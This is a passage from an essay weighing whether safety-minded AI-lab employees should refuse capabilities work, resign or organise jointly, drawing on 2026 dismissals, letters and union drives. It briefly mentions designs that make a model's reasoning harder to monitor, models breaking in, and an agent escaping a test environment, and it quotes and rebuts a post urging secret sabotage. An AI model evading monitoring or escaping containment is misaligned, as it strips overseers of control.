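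If refusing led to dismissal in one case out of five, and nobody outside the lab heard about the other four, a dismissal would have to attract more than five times as much attention as a resignation for refusing to be the better choice. That seems unlikely, given how much attention Coxon received. A sidelined employee can still resign publicly later, which narrows the gap, but by then they may know less about the newest models, and the lab can blame the resignation on poor performance.

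A sidelined researcher who does no capabilities work can still slow a lab's progress by staying. If the lab has a fixed number of posts, it can't hire a replacement. In the worked model, it then loses the full 3.5 hours of progress a year, instead of the 42 minutes it loses when it can hire someone nearly as good.

In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a commenter says that people with a purely "ceremonial" safety role, who can't change what the lab does, can still keep track of what it is building and use that knowledge later in their careers. Alex Turner's experience at Google DeepMind suggests how little an employee may achieve even when the lab tolerates them, although he was objecting to a military contract. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the alternative he proposed, but that it was left to "wilt unattended" until Google signed the deal.

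What an employee refuses to do makes a big difference. Someone who refuses one task but carries on with others is making a limited request that colleagues can respect. If they refuse all work, the company can truthfully say that it fired them for not working. Safety staff face a particular difficulty because the company rarely asks them to do anything that would sound shocking in a headline. A researcher who refused to test a new model for dangerous abilities because the test would help the lab release it would struggle to explain the refusal to a newspaper.

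A refusal is also harder for outsiders to check than a resignation, because only colleagues know whether someone who stayed at the company has stopped doing harmful work. That person may gradually make exceptions and still think of themselves as refusing.

paulb, a commenter on the EA Forum, has suggested a more secretive version, in which worried staff stay until the company fires them and do their best to slow progress, preferably without making it obvious. Someone replied that it would be better to refuse openly and try to change the lab's culture. Open refusal is also more honest. Someone who deliberately does a job badly is deceiving colleagues, and if the lab found out, its managers would have a good reason to distrust other worried employees, including those who monitor its models.

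The proposal suits an experienced employee with a specific objection and colleagues who respect them. It makes little sense for someone thinking of joining a lab in order to refuse later, since they would have to do the work they object to until they earned that respect.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three prominent safety researchers who had publicly criticised the company or the industry. None of them is publicly known to have refused any work. Korbak had earlier written, as Zvi Mowshowitz records, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

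Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the investigation to a September article about a design in Astra that makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the article as a leak and suspected the three researchers of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

OpenAI's security team called three of its researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The team found that some of them had set their messages to an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

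The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says the company told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
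- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email inbox. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being the source of the article and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, let safety staff continue talking openly with outside experts, and set clear rules for those contacts.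 In a separate post quoted by the Associated Press (2026), Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers about monitorability and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but again gave no details.

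Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish. The disappearing messages aren't proof either way, since a person might use them to hide a leak or as a sensible precaution. But OpenAI said that it is extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, and Wang describes that kind of mistake, so either she has left out something important or OpenAI did not treat her the way it says it treats staff.

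In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to fire him. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers, which he says contained nothing confidential. Two similar disputes give some reason for suspicion, but if a company's safety staff often talk to outsiders, they will also commit more real breaches of confidentiality.

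The case shows that a safety job, a strong reputation and permission to criticise the company don't make an employee secure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fires people who refuse capabilities work. It also weakens the refusal proposal's assumption that bad publicity would stop a lab from firing a respected researcher. OpenAI fired three at once, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. The case has little to do with dissent if OpenAI is right about its motives, but if the researchers are right, the company used a neutral reason to remove people it found inconvenient, as critics of the proposal predicted a lab would.

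Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they may frighten other staff. Wang said she worried that employees would now be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was really going on. That matters to anyone in a safety-only role, because they have to talk to outsiders to investigate an incident with METR or agree on a monitoring standard with other labs.

In October, Anthropic set out a rule on such contacts when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access". According to Hindustan Times, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. This rule is much clearer than what the three say they faced at OpenAI. But an architecture can determine whether people can follow a model's reasoning, so Anthropic's staff may be unable to discuss with METR one of the dangers that most worried Korbak and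 his colleagues.

### Shares and promises of silence

Until 2024, OpenAI could make it very expensive for departing employees to criticise it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* describes a Vox report that the company's exit agreement banned former staff from criticising it for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for some people was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said he had given up his equity to remain free to criticise the company.

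After the report appeared, Altman said OpenAI would change the agreement. In *OpenAI exodus*, Mowshowitz wanted the company to also return Kokotajlo's shares and unconditionally release all current and former staff from the promise. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, and released most of them from the promise. Later that year, Anthropic pledged not to use such terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Confidentiality agreements still apply at both companies, so a former employee can call a lab reckless but may not be free to reveal the evidence.

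People who leave still lose their unvested shares, as Coxon did. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and resigns after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. If the share price has doubled by then, she gives up $5 million. The more the lab succeeds, the more money she loses by leaving, even if its success is what worries her.

If the researcher stays but openly stops doing harmful work, and the lab sidelines her for six months before firing her, she will draw her salary and another $500,000 of her shares will vest at the original price. The proposal's author thought refusing would be a more costly signal than resigning, but it may cost the researcher less money. A sceptical colleague could reasonably suspect she was staying for the money. One reader of the proposal mentioned donating the salary, which would answer this suspicion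 if she gave away the new shares too.

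## Do safety-minded staff change the lab, or does the lab change them?

People who stay at a lab despite their fears usually believe they can influence its decisions. Those who urge them to leave often worry about value drift, a gradual change in a person's convictions caused by their workplace, colleagues and pay. Both can happen to the same person. A researcher might persuade her employer to let in outside auditors and, over the same three years, come to think that making pretraining cheaper isn't so bad.

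### Decisions that staff may have changed

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in a 2026 episode that holding AI companies to account has a "pretty remarkable" record for the modest effort it has taken. That effort includes staff objecting or resigning publicly, journalists investigating, and experts explaining what a company has done wrong. He thinks this works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear they will struggle to keep staff and hire others if employees decide they are working for the bad guys.

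OpenAI's exit agreement is a good example of pressure changing a lab. OpenAI began to withdraw its threat to former employees' shares within days of a journalist publishing the terms that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. The link between the pressure and the change is strong because the company reversed the same policy that people had complained about. But it took both a journalist and a defiant employee, and Wiblin's record doesn't show how much each contributed.

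*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes more recent decisions that staff may have influenced. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

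An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy ultimately depends on what it sees in its own technology. Employees may exaggerate their influence, and the company has reason to play it down. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source had no obvious reason to flatter them, so the complaint makes it more likely that they had some influence. But Curi also reports that executives have adapted to a political backlash against AI. Because they expect some regulation, they would rather shape it than simply resist it, so OpenAI might have backed both bills even if its researchers had said nothing. The case for staff influence is somewhat stronger for Brockman's donation, because researchers had criticised that group.

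For someone worried about extinction, the summer's pauses in training matter more than either decision. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the July letter, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed by September. But the companies were also investigating break-ins by their models, which gave them a reason to pause even without the letter. According to another article in Fortune (2026), the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. When a company's leaders sign the same letter as their staff, outsiders can't easily tell whether the staff persuaded them.

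Staff have had mixed results in influencing military contracts. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But when OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them they didn't "get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were right, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

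Curi attributes the researchers' power to their scarcity, which has pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Capabilities researchers hold most of this power, because a lab that loses a safety researcher doesn't fall behind its rivals. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three prominent safety researchers. Someone who refuses capabilities work may therefore give up much of their bargaining power. This is a reason to take a capabilities role, but only for the few researchers a lab would struggle to replace.

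Leaving doesn't always end a researcher's influence. Paul Christiano, who once worked on alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its non-profit in September 2026, which gives him a formal say that ordinary employees lack. Ghaffary (2026) quotes him in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* as saying that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

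### Anthropic's draft bill and its dropped pledge

Wiblin's episode also describes a fight that was still going on over a draft federal AI law. Anthropic had been privately showing the draft to people in Washington, and someone leaked it. Under the draft, the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court and proved that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks Anthropic also meant to take away the states' power to halt a dangerous model, although the leaked text would have left them that power.

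Heavy criticism quickly led Dario Amodei to concede that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the part on state law. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's first explanations had made things worse and Amodei's later response was better, but he still found the situation troubling. According to Wiblin, the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not stop a training run, which is the power that matters most to him. He urges Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. He also complains that the company's private lobbying had made it hard for insiders as well as outsiders to object earlier. If so, most employees were little better placed than outsiders to object early.

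Anthropic had already made a bigger change in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change even though it employs some of the people in the industry who are most worried about catastrophic risk.

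This is probably the strongest evidence against Wiblin's optimism, but it has two possible explanations. Safety-minded staff may have objected and lost, or many of them may have agreed because they thought that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful company. Someone who fears value drift would say that staff who agreed had adopted their employer's reasoning, but those staff might answer that they had learned how fast competitors were moving.

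The decision also casts doubt on whether companies need to worry about recruitment. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic about three months later because of its reputation for safety. One recruit is weak evidence, but if a company can still attract people like him after dropping its best-known safety promise, it has less to fear from disappointed staff than Wiblin suggests.

### What staff were already saying in private

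A September *New York Times* report, republished by The Irish Times, draws on interviews with a dozen employees of several AI companies. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." According to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, the newspaper saw the chat, so the quote doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Six of the employees said workers were now urging top executives to pause development. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

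These Anthropic employees were clearly still afraid. But they had apparently been telling each other so for some time, and executives called for a slower pace only after Coxon publicly resigned. This suggests that private argument alone had achieved little. The executives also had strong reasons to carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, they feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and Chinese companies had competitive models.

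### How a lab could change its staff

Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks that people at capabilities labs tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that much of this comes from social conformity and motivated reasoning. Expert 4 imagines someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, and comes to admire what they build. This person ends up saying that the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument for that conclusion that they would have accepted on their first day.

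Money can have the same effect without anyone offering a bribe. A researcher who would lose her unvested shares by resigning may check the arguments for leaving more carefully than those for staying.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the charge much more harshly in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She says anyone who joins a frontier lab to influence it is deluded. She thinks one effective altruist can't change a company of 1,000 people that has duties to investors and is racing its rivals, so the influence "goes entirely the other way". In 2016 she had favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, when the company was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks they had lost that chance by the time ChatGPT succeeded.

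A commenter on her post made a more careful version of the argument, saying that people overestimate how much they influence others and underestimate how much others influence them, although the total influence exerted and received within a group must be equal. Suppose a newcomer puts the risk of extinction at 30 per cent and her 999 colleagues all put it at 5 per cent. Each year, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the average view of the others. In the first year she falls to 27.5 per cent, while each colleague rises by only 0.0025 percentage points. Their rises add up to her fall, but she has moved about 1,000 times as far as any one of them. After five years she is just under 20 per cent.

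However, companies don't make decisions by averaging everyone's opinion. She may achieve more by persuading the head of research than by slightly worrying 999 other people. Her views also drift more slowly if many colleagues share them, as they seem to at Anthropic. Another commenter said that Elmore's claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match their impression of people at the labs.

A lab's staff can also become less worried on average without anyone changing their mind, if worried people leave faster. Suppose a lab hires 500 worried researchers and 500 who aren't worried, and each year a fifth of the first group and a tenth of the second resign. After five years, 164 worried researchers and 295 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from half to 36 per cent. A visitor could mistake this for the lab having changed people's minds. Labs may also hire fewer worried people to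 begin with, so Expert 1's "have or develop" covers two different explanations.

Some evidence suggests that more time at a lab doesn't always make people calmer. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more concerned, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (his post appears in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). But senior employees haven't always been at a lab the longest, and some may have been worried from the start, as Anthropic's founders were.

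Elmore thinks the worst harm is that labs keep people quiet. People may have signed confidentiality agreements, hope for a job at a lab, or not want to offend friends who work there. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the *New York Times* that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Elmore was probably right about the silence when she wrote in April 2025, but too pessimistic about how long it would last, since several employees warned the public in September 2026 while keeping their jobs.

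### Safeguards against drift

The commenter who wrote about influence also suggested precautions for people who join a lab anyway. They could:

- plan in advance how to check, as objectively as possible, whether the lab is changing their views;
- live well below their salary, so that they can afford to leave;
- keep enough friends outside the lab that leaving would not cost them their social life;
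- announce some events that would make them seriously consider leaving, and others that would make them leave.

The commenter conceded that all of these measures might fail. Saving money is probably the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on good judgement later. Someone who earns $400,000 after tax and spends $100,000 saves three years' living costs every year. But savings don't remove other reasons to stay, such as unvested shares and the loss of status on leaving. A self-check is weaker, because someone whose views have drifted would be judging their own answers. It would help to write down one's views before joining and ask a friend outside the lab to compare them with later answers.

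Limits announced in advance can be hard to keep. Anthropic said publicly what would make it stop, then dropped that pledge as competition grew. An employee can do the same, and will often have a good reason at the time. A limit that someone else can verify, such as "I will resign if the company releases a model that its own testers could not clear", is harder to reinterpret than a promise to leave if things become too dangerous.

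Expert 1 would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spent some time at the labs and some outside them. Someone who only works at the labs can settle into a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted and never get round to the safety work they came to do. Expert 4's condition of keeping worried friends has a similar purpose, since both mean spending time with people who would notice the person changing.

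### Accounts from people who stayed and people who left

In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They left in different years and for different reasons, including military contracts and the effect of AI on jobs. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese essay on the interviews, argues that the eight already knew about the danger when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

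Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. He described the usual justification for joining the race as a kind of moral debt. A company builds up power now and promises to use it for good later, but it gains that power by advancing the technology it fears. It can keep postponing the good it promised as long as a competitor is still in the race.

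Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because it expected such large benefits, while Anthropic stressed the danger but needed to believe that its competitors were worse. A worried person would probably find Anthropic's view easier to adopt, since it lets them stay worried and keep working.

Coxon described something similar, saying that colleagues could politely tell each other they were about to destroy the world and then end the video call. He also thought that staying at a lab was a way of coping with powerlessness, because watching the next model train makes people feel a little safer. A survey could easily miss this kind of drift, because Coxon's colleagues might give the same estimate of the risk every year while becoming steadily more used to acting contrary to it. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research,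 resigned in February 2026 (CNN, 2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself as well as in the company.

Staff can also be too busy to change the lab much. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October, arguing that labs should run like nuclear power plants. According to Huxiu, he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 releases, and he and his colleagues hurried from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. He may have kept his convictions and still had few chances to act on them.

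Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind warned viewers in Palisade Research's interviews that people who stayed may be biased. People who left also have a decision to justify. Someone who gave up millions of dollars would rather believe that staying was hopeless than that another year of arguing might have worked.

### Telling learning from conformity

None of these accounts has a comparison group. Kokotajlo can describe how leaders responded to him, but nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if he and others like him had never worked there. People also choose whether to talk to reporters. Employees who became less worried and happily stayed, or who quietly persuaded a manager to cancel a risky project, have little reason to give an interview about it.

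Even a clear change of belief wouldn't prove that a lab had corrupted anyone. Suppose a researcher joined in 2022 because she feared that more capable models would ignore instructions. If she has since watched them follow instructions better, she has some reason to worry less. Conformity can increase worry as well as reduce it. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz calls the wave of warnings from insiders a "preference cascade", in which people voice an opinion they had hidden because others have started to. Some insiders may also have adopted the fear because their colleagues had.

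A study could distinguish between these explanations if it began before people joined a lab. Researchers could ask applicants about their views, then repeat the same questions in confidence every six months for several years. They could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be fairly similar. They would have to keep asking people who resigned, or the departure of worried staff would look like a change of mind.

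Employees would learn things that outsiders don't know, so the researchers could give half of the rejected applicants regular confidential briefings on the labs' findings. Suppose everyone starts at 20 per cent, and after three years the employees are at 12 per cent, the briefed applicants at 17 and the other rejected applicants at 19. Public news then explains one point of the employees' eight-point fall, and the briefings explain another two. The remaining five may come from pay and colleagues, or from experience that a briefing can't convey. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference.

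Expert 4's description suggests a way to examine the remaining five points. Employees who changed their minds would write down why, and people who still held the employees' original views would read the reasons without knowing who wrote them. If the reasons persuaded these readers, the employees had probably learned something. Researchers could also ask employees for forecasts that could soon be checked. Mowshowitz mentions that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect its model Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Employees who have learned from their work should predict such things better than outsiders. If they don't, and their old worries return soon after they leave or their shares vest, conformity or money becomes the more likely explanation for their change of mind.

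A lab would have to agree to the briefings and let its staff answer in confidence. Without a lab's help, researchers could still survey trainees in a programme such as MATS before they take jobs and follow them afterwards, but they could not rule out that the people who chose labs were already different from those who did not.

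## Refusing together

A lab can sideline, fire or replace one employee who refuses capabilities work, but it would find this much harder with 200 at once. In the labour model, a lab of 1,000 researchers that lost 200 and replaced nobody would end the year about a month behind, but only six days behind if it replaced them all with people 80 per cent as good. Finding 200 such people is far harder than finding one, especially if researchers at rival labs are refusing too.

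Firing all 200 would make little sense, because it would cause the delay they wanted. But this protects only people the company needs. In 2024 Google fired employees who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) puts the number at 28, and Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* puts it at 50. Either way, they were a tiny part of Google's workforce.

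Staff at one company also can't stop its rivals from doing the work. Lovely recounts that Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after widespread staff opposition, and that Palantir took it over. If staff at every company capable of the work refuse together, no company can get ahead by doing it.

### A conditional pledge

Suppose each of 201 researchers would stop capabilities work if the other 200 did. None would stop alone, because a researcher who did would lose their job and shares and barely slow the lab. So they all keep working, although each would rather they all stopped.

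Researchers who are unwilling to stop capabilities work on their own could each sign a pledge that reads "I will stop if at least 200 others do" and give it to a lawyer who keeps the names secret. If only 150 people sign, nobody has to stop, and their employers never learn who signed. Once 201 have signed, the lawyer tells them and they all stop on the same day. A researcher who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that enough colleagues will join her can still sign, because she loses nothing if they don't.

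People will differ in how many others they want to stop with them. Say 60 researchers would stop if 50 others did, 150 would stop if 200 others did, and 300 would stop only if 600 others did. The lawyer can look for the largest group in which everyone's condition holds, which here is the 210 people in the first two groups. But if ten of the 150 withdraw, the remaining 140 each have only 199 others with them, so they drop out too, leaving 60.

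No such pledge among lab staff is publicly known. Some protesters have asked chief executives to pledge to pause if everyone else does. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* doubts that such a conditional demand can draw large crowds. A conditional pledge might work better among lab staff, who have more to lose by acting alone.

### Where the pledge can fail

If 40 of the 201 signatures are false, 161 people will stop work believing that 200 others have joined them. The lawyer can prevent most of this by checking that each signer works at a lab. It is harder to deal with people who sign sincerely and then back out, hoping to keep their jobs while the others stop. If a tenth of signers do so, the organisers need about 224 signatures to get 201 people to stop. They could begin with a one-day stoppage, which would show who keeps their word before anyone risks much.

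The number of signers is also a poor measure of how much work would stop. Ten exceptional pretraining researchers might matter as much as 200 average ones. If most of the signers were safety researchers who stopped all their work, the lab would become less safe without slowing down much. A better pledge would cover only capabilities work and require, for example, at least 50 signers from pretraining teams.

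If 201 signers at Anthropic are enough to trigger a pledge, their refusal might give OpenAI the lead. Signers can avoid this by requiring a minimum number from each leading lab, but then one lab with few worried employees can keep the pledge from ever taking effect.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action by lab employees so far is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is more modest than a call for a slowdown, which is how people often describe the letter. The signers wrote that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text.

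On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the next day the total had passed 1,200, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. xAI was the only leading American lab absent from the list.

Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired, put the number of signers at 1,386. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she said she was "guesstimating" that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn's figures and counted 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone. He calculated that the signers on the first evening made up 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind,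 or 4 per cent overall. All 1,386 signers would be about 5 per cent of Trask's total. His total presumably includes many people in sales and administration, so neither estimate shows what share of capabilities researchers signed.

Signing the letter is also different from refusing work. The physicists who boycotted missile defence promised to turn down research money, but nobody who signed "Pacing the Frontier" promised to make any immediate change. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed, and commented that he used to wish it were easier to find "big training wins" but now rather wished it were harder, though he didn't say he would stop looking for them.

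Most signers risked little with their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, Dario Amodei signed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Irish Times reports that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

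Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. Mowshowitz also thought its wording was soft, but defended it because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary. A pledge to stop work would have to be more specific, and so would attract fewer people. Still, the letter helped worried employees identify some of their allies at other labs, which they would need to do before planning anything riskier.

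### Organising across companies

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The Irish Times reports that the group's founders want stronger safeguards and hope to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told employees considering leaving that they should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group offers an alternative to resigning, but it has not publicly asked its members to refuse capabilities work.

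In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that employees organise at each lab and make agreements across companies. They wouldn't need a formally recognised union, and could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He suggested demands that a lab could meet, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees by a fixed date, or disclosing how it divides its computing power. He also thought that employees who fear for their jobs might join a campaign against fully automated AI research even if they don't worry about extinction.

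His main example concerns looped transformers, which would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's managers tell researchers to build one because otherwise Anthropic will build one first. The OpenAI group asks the Anthropic group whether it would strike if Anthropic built one. If it would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead.

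According to Alexander, US law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union, and the company can't fire them for organising or striking. He says they can also strike over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions, but the company can then fire them. He doesn't think this matters much, because good researchers are so hard to replace that a lab would be reluctant to fire dozens of them.

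Under this plan, OpenAI's staff might have to reveal that OpenAI is considering a design in order to ask Anthropic's staff about it. OpenAI fired Wang and her two colleagues after an investigation into a suspected leak about such a design. The groups could avoid such disclosures by publicly listing, in advance, the kinds of work they would refuse, without saying whether their employers plan to do any of it. But each group would still have to trust the other to notice and report when its own company started such work, which may be hard if the company lets only a few people know about the project.

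### Refusing openly and slacking in secret

Early in 2026 OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon on terms that Anthropic had rejected, and some people said OpenAI's staff were morally obliged to quit. The online post *OpenAI employees*, which objected to military use and not to extinction risk, said they could stay but should stop doing good work. It suggested that they ignore bugs, only pretend to review code written by AI, and blame recently departed colleagues when something went wrong.

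Several readers called this dishonest. One argued that every contract contains an unwritten promise not to trick the other side, and that an employee who thinks OpenAI does harm can simply leave. Another replied that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't owe the company their best efforts. The author added that OpenAI had broken its own promise to benefit humanity first. A partly sympathetic reader distinguished working to rule, in which staff do only what their jobs require, from sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in the code.

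Google DeepMind staff who want a union have discussed "research strikes". According to a report in *The Guardian* quoted by Lovely, they would avoid work expected to improve Gemini significantly but continue with minor updates to escape detection. After OpenAI's October dismissals, Mishkin wrote more light-heartedly, "Now is a great time to pace," and advised staff to take a long lunch and call their mothers.

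An employee who refuses openly tells the lab which work they won't do, so managers can negotiate, find someone else or fire them. Slacking in secret is dishonest, because the employee takes the salary while managers and colleagues rely on work that isn't being done properly. It can also be dangerous, since a bug that an engineer at OpenAI ignores may let an agent out of its test environment.

Secrecy also makes joint refusal harder. Researchers at Anthropic can't tell whether people at OpenAI are keeping a secret promise to work slowly, and OpenAI won't offer concessions to end a slowdown it doesn't know about. One reader of *OpenAI employees* objected that slower work at OpenAI might only help Google DeepMind or xAI win the race. This is a fair objection to secretly working slowly at one company, and it gives researchers a reason to organise openly at several.

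### Foreign rivals, antitrust law and automation

Chinese companies have competitive models, and researchers at American labs can't make promises for them. Alexander admits that DeepSeek, or even Meta, could build a looped transformer after OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff had refused. He hopes the rest of the industry would adopt their agreement as a standard, or that governments would make it part of an international deal. Until that happens, a joint refusal in America can delay the first dangerous system only by the length of American labs' lead. That delay may make a short or narrow refusal worthwhile, but it is a weak reason to stop indefinitely.

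Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make certain agreements, is another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic have feared that an agreement between them to slow down would break it. Alexander replies that governments scrutinise deals between unions less closely than deals between companies. But he concedes that his looped-transformer example may be legally borderline, particularly if it looks like a disguised agreement between the two chief executives. A court might well suspect one, since both companies endorsed the July letter. Alexander would go ahead anyway, because he expects weak penalties and thinks AGI might arrive before a court ruled. Employees with families and mortgages might reasonably want a lawyer's opinion first.

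AI may also take over the work that gives researchers their bargaining power. Alexander thinks this could begin as early as 2027. In May 2026 Lovely doubted claims that AI might fully automate AI research by the end of that year. Both conclude that employees should use their power while they have it. This is sensible, but a lab that expects a strike also has a stronger reason to automate its research, which many of the strikers would most want to prevent. The strikers could reduce this risk by making a halt to that automation one of their first demands.

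### Strikes and near-strikes up to December 2026

No group of researchers at a frontier lab is publicly known to have gone on strike or jointly stopped capabilities work. DeepMind's London staff have come closest, and their main objection is to military uses of AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that in May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed a bid for union recognition. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* quotes Google's reply that there had been "no vote to unionise", and it is true that the staff as a whole had not voted.

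Talks with the company failed. On 12 November the union and its partner, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by 1 December staff were preparing to vote on whether the union should negotiate for about 1,200 people.

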